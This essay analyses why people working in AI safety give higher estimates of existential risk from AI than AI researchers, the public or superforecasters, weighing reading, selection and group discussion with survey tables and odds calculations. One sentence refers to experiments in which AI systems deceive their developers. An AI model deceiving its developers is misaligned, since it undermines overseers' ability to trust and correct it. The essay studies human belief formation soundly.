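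The sceptics' results are evidence against a simple version of the exposure explanation, in which people give low estimates only because they haven't understood the arguments. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and the typical sceptic had spent two working weeks on the subject. But the organisers chose people because they strongly disagreed, so the sceptics were probably harder to persuade than an ordinary reader. Superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, mostly working alone, had also given estimates well below his.

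Part of the disagreement was about what kind of argument to trust. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for forecasting. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and often started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has led to the extinction of others. Someone who distrusts long chains of reasoning will probably discount each new one just as much, whether they read it or hear it from a colleague.

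Other people's opinions still mattered to both groups. One of the most informative questions for them was whether their peers would change their estimates by 2030. The Institute suspects that they would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. They might also change their own estimates because they want to agree with their peers.

### Why these projects don't test group polarization

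Group polarization happens among people who already lean the same way, but both forecasting projects had people with opposing views try to persuade each other. Earlier research suggests that discussion in groups like that would bring people's views closer together.

Vinokur and Burnstein (1978, *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*) ran two experiments with 455 students, dividing each group into similar-sized camps on either side of an issue. After discussion, the camps moved much closer together. The groups as a whole also became slightly more extreme in one direction, but this effect was small compared with the convergence. Vinokur and Burnstein had predicted the convergence, reasoning that each camp would hear arguments it didn't already know.

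It is therefore surprising that the AI forecasters converged so little. One possible reason is that many of them already knew the other side's arguments. Vinokur and Burnstein found less convergence on more popular topics, where people had presumably already heard more of the arguments. The forecasters may also have thought much harder about their initial positions than the students had, and some had publicly committed to a view of AI.

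Studies of other subjects have looked for polarization and not found it, but they have mostly used mixed groups too. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) analyses an experiment in which nearly 2,800 Americans sat at randomly assigned tables of about eight at 19 town hall meetings. Arguments changed participants' opinions more than the ideological leaning of their table did. Sandefur and colleagues also found no sign that a discussion group's initial views influenced its members. But each of their groups had about 15 randomly chosen people, so the groups' average opinions can't have differed much, and few groups can have been as one-sided as a room full of people who all worry about AI.

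No published experiment appears to have put like-minded people together to discuss AI risk and compared them with people who only read about it. Courses such as the Cambridge seminar have no comparison group that only reads.

In a proper test, people would give a risk estimate, all read the same article, and give a second estimate. Each would then either discuss the article with people whose initial estimates were similarly high or low, discuss it in a mixed group, or think about it alone for the same length of time. Group polarization predicts that the worried groups would raise their estimates more than worried people thinking alone, and that the sceptical groups would lower theirs.

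A study could have some participants join a discussion among like-minded people and have others only read the transcript. If the readers' estimates changed as much as those of the people who took part, the arguments would be enough to explain the change. If the estimates of those who took part changed more, talking or belonging to the group must have added something.

The researchers would need many separate groups because members of a group influence one another. One forceful speaker could change the risk estimates of everyone else at a table, so 20 tables of five would provide much less evidence than 100 people reading alone.

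## Could reading alone account for the higher estimates in AI safety?

Nobody has measured how far reading has shifted the risk estimates of people in AI safety. The next best approach is to work out how much reading it would take to explain the difference between their estimates and other people's, then check whether that amount is consistent with the other evidence.

### How large is the difference?

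In May 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* gave figures from researchers at organisations such as OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked. Later surveys asked different people about different outcomes:

| People asked | Outcome in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 people working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | Future drastically less valuable because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
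| The same 44 people | Future drastically less valuable because humanity does too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| 75 people working on AI safety and governance, 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
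| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19% |
| About 500 Americans, 2024, before reading | Very advanced AI, if developed, makes humanity extinct or "substantially disempowered" | 11% | 24% |
| 500 Americans and Dutch people, 2022, before reading | AI causes human extinction in the next century | Not stated | 13.5% |
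| 89 people at the Harvard book talk, March 2026, before the talk | Same as the 5% question for AI researchers, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50% | 50.5% |

Reasonable working figures for the typical risk estimate are 5% among AI researchers and 25% among people in AI safety. The 5% is the AI researchers' median on the question closest to the definition of a risk estimate. The 25% is the median from the 2026 meeting, and it lies between the two medians in Bensinger's survey. Going from 5% to 25% raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:3, a factor of 6.3.

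The means are closer together. Going from the researchers' 16% to the 34% at the 2026 meeting multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

Wording could account for a good part of either gap. Bensinger's questions covered futures in which humanity survives but loses most of what it could have had. One respondent answered 50% to the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, but added that the answer would be about 15% if the question excluded futures where AI never becomes capable enough to help. Switching between those readings changes the odds by a factor of 5.7, nearly the whole working difference, even though the respondent's beliefs stay the same.

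The estimates also come from different years. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still describing the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the researchers' question to 241 language models, still uses the 2023 answers for comparison. AI researchers may give higher estimates now, after three years of rapid progress. Kestin and Soares mention the passage of time as one reason their Harvard audience's estimates were so much higher than the researchers'.

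The difference nearly disappears when the question is only about extinction by a fixed date. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 15 specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts, a factor of 1.6 in odds. With so few specialists, their true median could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. People who study existential risk in general are also not quite the same group as people in AI safety.

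### Compared with whom?

In the table's figures, people working in AI safety do not give higher estimates than the general public, so there is no gap for reading to explain. The 75 people working on AI safety and governance had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. The Americans in the AI Impacts polls, before reading any arguments, had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%.

Some people type 50 to mean that they don't know, so the public's answers shouldn't be taken at face value. Grace and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the tournament's organisers asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways and got answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million. The much lower answers came from people who had seen example odds for other unlikely events. Because the public baseline depends so heavily on how the question is asked, we can't use it to work out how much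 reading would have to raise someone's estimate to explain the higher ones in AI safety.

AI researchers are a better comparison because they are used to numbers and know the technology. As expected, their estimates are also lower than those of the AI safety community. In 2023, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. On a similar question, three quarters of the people who entered a forecasting survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave more than 10% (*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*). Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

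People in AI safety give much higher risk estimates than superforecasters, who gave 0.38% in the 2022 tournament. A person would have to multiply their odds by about 87 to go from 0.38% to 25%.

### Do the surveys attract worried people?

Several AI researchers think the 2023 survey exaggerated how alarmed their field is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions because many seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, and suspects that people who are keen to be heard are more likely to reply. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam replied but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would wipe out humanity.

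About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so this kind of bias could be large. But AI Impacts has a good answer to part of the criticism. Among researchers who had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought, the median was still 5%. These researchers probably didn't spend 15 minutes on a survey to warn people about a subject they had barely considered, and may have taken part for the $50 payment.

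That doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who skipped the survey because they dislike the questions. If there are many of them, the true median is below 5% and the difference to explain is larger. In a 2019 survey of researchers from two of the same conferences, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%. Going from 2% to 25% means multiplying the odds by about 16.

On the AI safety side, the bias probably runs the other way and makes the difference look too large. Bensinger's respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high. MIRI staff also gave far higher answers than anyone else. Their median on the question about AI systems not doing what people intended was 70%, compared with 26% for people who named other organisations. In the other 2021 survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, which may partly explain why its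 estimates were so much lower. That survey also offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

A critic of the 2026 survey complained that the organisers had invited people who mostly share one set of views and given them influential memos to read. The organisers replied that many respondents probably answered before reading the memos.

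Some of this bias is a real cause of the field's high estimates, not a flaw in the measurement. Someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to become a leader in AI safety, so even a perfect survey of everyone in the field would produce high estimates.

### How many articles would it take?

The average rise in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study was equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.6. Four such articles or videos would multiply the odds by about 6.6, which would take a person from 5% to about 26% if none of the effect faded. If we use the means instead, two would be enough. Anyone working in AI safety has read far more than that.

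In the AI Impacts polls, by contrast, reading an argument raised the mean estimate of 24% by an average of 1.3 percentage points, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.07. At that rate, a person would need to read about 26 such arguments to go from 5% to 25%. If the same rise is measured from the polls' median of 11%, it multiplies the odds by 1.13 and the person would need about 15, which is still more than the ten arguments on AI Impacts' list.

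Both calculations treat the whole before-and-after change as an effect of the material. Research on asking people the same question twice suggests that the article or video itself may have caused only 3 of the Observatory's 7 points. In that case, each item would multiply the odds by about 1.27, and the number of items needed would rise from four to eight.

Shifts in people's estimates also fade. If only half of each shift lasts, a person needs two to get the same lasting change as one that didn't fade. The table applies some retention rates from persuasion research on other subjects.

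| Share of each shift that lasts | Observatory's whole shift (odds × 1.6) | 3 points of the Observatory's shift (odds × 1.27) | AI Impacts shift (odds × 1.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 | 8 | 26 |
| 60% (upper estimate after a month) | 6 | 13 | 44 |
| 30% (lower estimate after a month) | 13 | 26 | 88 |
| 14% (AI conversations after 5–10 months) | 27 | 56 | 188 |

Someone who reads about AI risk for a living could reach most of these numbers. Even 56 articles is about one a week for a year. The numbers in the last column are harder to believe, mainly because there aren't 188 different arguments to read.

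The table assumes that whatever remains of a shift is permanent, but it may keep fading. Suppose 40% of a shift remains after one month and that remainder halves every six months, which roughly fits the follow-ups described earlier. If a person starts at 5% and reads one article a month, each as effective as the Observatory's, their estimate would level off at about 24%, measured just before each new article. With arguments as weak as those in the AI Impacts polls, it would level off just above 6%.

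If this version of the exposure explanation is right, people in AI safety hold high estimates because they keep reading. If the monthly reader stopped, their estimate would be below 8% about a year later. So the estimates of people who leave the field and lose interest in the subject should move back towards everyone else's, and measuring whether they do would help test the explanation.

### Where the arithmetic could go wrong

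The calculation uses the average change as if it were each person's change. If a few people in the Observatory's study raised their estimates a lot while most didn't change theirs, a second article might affect a few different people, the same few again, or nobody.

A more serious assumption is that the fourth article has as much effect as the first, even if it repeats the same argument. If each article instead has half the effect of the one before, the total effect stays below twice that of the first, however many articles someone reads. A reader who starts at 5% would then never get past about 12%, even if the effects never faded.

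Whether reading alone could account for the higher estimates in AI safety depends mostly on how soon people run out of new arguments to read, and no one has measured this well for AI risk. People in AI safety have more than one argument to read. They also read about experiments in which AI systems deceive their developers, failed attempts to prevent this, and faster progress than they expected, all of which could count as new evidence. An experiment that gives everyone a single introductory article doesn't measure the effect of this further reading.

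The calculation also assumes that an AI researcher who starts at 5% would change their estimate by as much as members of the public did. Field's short readings had no clear effect on people with machine learning experience, although the study was too small to rule out an effect of the usual size.

### Do people who have thought more give higher estimates?

If exposure explains the difference, estimates should rise with familiarity, and among AI researchers they do, a little. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Going from 5% to 9% multiplies the odds by 1.9, which is somewhat more than the Observatory shift. It is about a third of the way from 5% to 25% on a scale where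 equal steps multiply the odds by the same factor.

The pattern was different when the same researchers gave probabilities for a range of outcomes from very capable AI. Both groups gave a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, but the median for an "extremely good" outcome was 15% among those who had thought more about the subject and 10% among the others. Reading warnings wouldn't obviously raise estimates of a good outcome, so perhaps people who think about the subject a lot expect AI to matter more.

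The medians are safer to use than another table in the preprint, which looks like much stronger evidence but contradicts them. In that table, 71% of researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. One of the two tables must be wrong, because a group with a median of 5% can't have 71% of its members above 10%. The 71% also fits badly with the 38% of all researchers who gave at least 10%.

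Grace and colleagues themselves warn that people may think about the risk because it already worries them. People may also learn the vocabulary of AI safety because they already take the risk seriously, which could explain the weak link Field found between the two. At Harvard, familiarity was not linked to people's estimates before the talk, though newcomers and experts may have had different reasons for coming.

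A better test is to watch what happens to a group when its exposure suddenly increases. This happened to AI researchers between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, two widely publicised open letters warned about advanced AI, and newspapers that had ignored the subject began to cover it. The researchers' answers hardly moved:

| Question to AI researchers | 2022 | 2023 |
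|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment: median | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment: mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment: median | 10% | 10% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment: mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

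The figures in the last two rows fell. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, when far fewer researchers could have encountered the argument.

This weakens the exposure explanation but doesn't rule it out. The two surveys reached mostly different people, and only about 150 answered each of the extinction questions in 2022. Researchers may already have known the argument, as most of those Gates interviewed in early 2022 did. The 2023 coverage also included prominent sceptics, and exposure to both sides might not raise anyone's estimate. Reading headlines is also very different from reading a book. Still, if a few articles could move a typical AI researcher most of the way to 25%, estimates should have risen at least a little in the year when those articles were widespread.

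### Do newcomers move most, and do well-read outsiders end up high?

The prediction that newcomers change their views most fits the Harvard audience well. But the interviews with AI researchers provide only weak evidence of the same pattern, and people with conspiracy beliefs didn't show it.

The exposure explanation fits least well for outsiders who have read a great deal. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report ended at 1%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration typically spent 80 hours on the subject, and their estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. If those hours had produced even four shifts the size of the Observatory one, the sceptics would have ended at about 0.65%.

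This test has a selection problem. Outsiders who read a lot and find the argument convincing may take a job in AI safety or start writing about the danger, and then they no longer count as outsiders. The well-read people who remain outside the field are disproportionately those whom the arguments failed to persuade, so looking only at them probably understates how persuasive the arguments are.

This problem is smaller for the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, because Good Judgment recruited them to read it. They hadn't spent years reading about AI risk on their own and then stayed out of the field. But neither they nor the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were typical readers. So these results show that an intelligent person can read a lot about AI risk and remain unmoved, but they are much weaker evidence of how many other people the reading would move.

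Researchers can also find an argument important without raising their risk estimates. In the 2023 survey, they read a short summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace and colleagues report that 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but many of them presumably expect somebody to solve it.

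Together, these results fit much better with reading having a large effect on some people and almost none on others than with it having a similar effect on everyone.

### When only the persuaded read on

Even if reading raises only some people's estimates, selection can help explain the higher estimates in AI safety, because the people who are convinced keep reading. Suppose 10,000 people estimate the risk at 5%, and each reads an article about AI risk. One in five finds it convincing and multiplies their odds by 1.6. The others are unmoved and never read about the subject again. Those who were convinced read a second article, one in five of them finds that convincing too, and so on.

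| Articles read | People still convinced | Their risk estimate | Average of all 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 (everyone at the start) | 5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 8% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 400 | 12% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 80 | 18% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 26% | 5.8% |

After four rounds, reading alone has raised 16 people's estimates from 5% to 26%, but the average of everyone who started has risen by less than 1 percentage point. If those 16 go to work in AI safety, a survey will find that the field's estimates are five times as high as the public's. Giving the first article to ordinary readers would raise their average estimate by about half a percentage point. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 20,000 readers and a control group of the same size to detect that rise reliably.

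AI safety is a small field, so even sixteen people in 10,000 could be a large group relative to its size. If ten million people read a first article, 16,000 would remain after the fourth, more than have completed BlueDot Impact's courses.

The example is probably too severe in assuming that being convinced by one article makes a person no more likely to be convinced by the next. Some people are more receptive to this kind of argument than others. At the opposite extreme, the same 2,000 people would find all four articles convincing and end up at 26%, which would raise the average of all 10,000 to about 9%. The truth is likely somewhere in between. Researchers have also measured average rises of 1 to 7 points after a single item, all larger than the half point in the example.

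Fading would make the separation sharper. The people who stop reading drift back to 5%, while those who continue get regular reminders.

Selection alone could also explain the higher estimates. In the 2023 survey, one AI researcher in ten already gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If AI safety recruited only from that tenth, its members would all give estimates of 25% or more without any of them having changed their mind. Knowing what people in AI safety believed before they read any of the arguments would help distinguish this explanation from the example with the 10,000 readers. Most of them would have started near 5% if the example is right, and at 25% or more if selection explains everything. The surveys of people in AI safety didn't include this question, and after years in the field many people would probably misremember their earlier estimates.

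### Is there anything left for discussion to explain?

Each of the 10,000 people in the example reads alone, forms an opinion and decides privately whether to read more, without knowing what the others think or how many have dropped out. Group polarization therefore can't have contributed. Yet the 16 who remain look like a group that has talked itself into an extreme view, because they agree with one another, they differ sharply from the public, and their estimates rose the longer they were involved.

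So high estimates in a like-minded community aren't by themselves evidence of group polarization. But the example doesn't show that discussion has no effect in the real community, because reading and discussion together could produce the same final figure. Suppose that in each round, reading multiplies a person's odds by 1.4 and talking about it afterwards multiplies them by another 1.15. After four rounds, that person also reaches 26%, but would have reached only 17% from reading alone. A survey would find 26% both here and in the earlier example.

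Discussion could also influence who stays in the field. A reader with a friend in AI safety has a reason to read a second article even if the first didn't interest them, while a lone sceptic in a reading group has a reason to stop coming. Either would change the make-up of the field, even if no conversation moved anyone towards the group's view.

The gap between MIRI and other AI safety organisations is a reason to suspect that something besides reading matters. MIRI's median estimate was 70%, compared with 26% at the other organisations. The odds differ by a factor of 6.6, slightly more than between AI researchers and the leaders at the 2026 meeting. Yet people at all of these organisations know the main arguments. Only five people in Bensinger's survey identified themselves as MIRI staff, but chance alone would not easily explain a median that high. Perhaps MIRI attracted unusually pessimistic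 people, or perhaps colleagues who talked every day raised one another's estimates. MIRI staff may also have read different things from people elsewhere, or weighed the same things differently.
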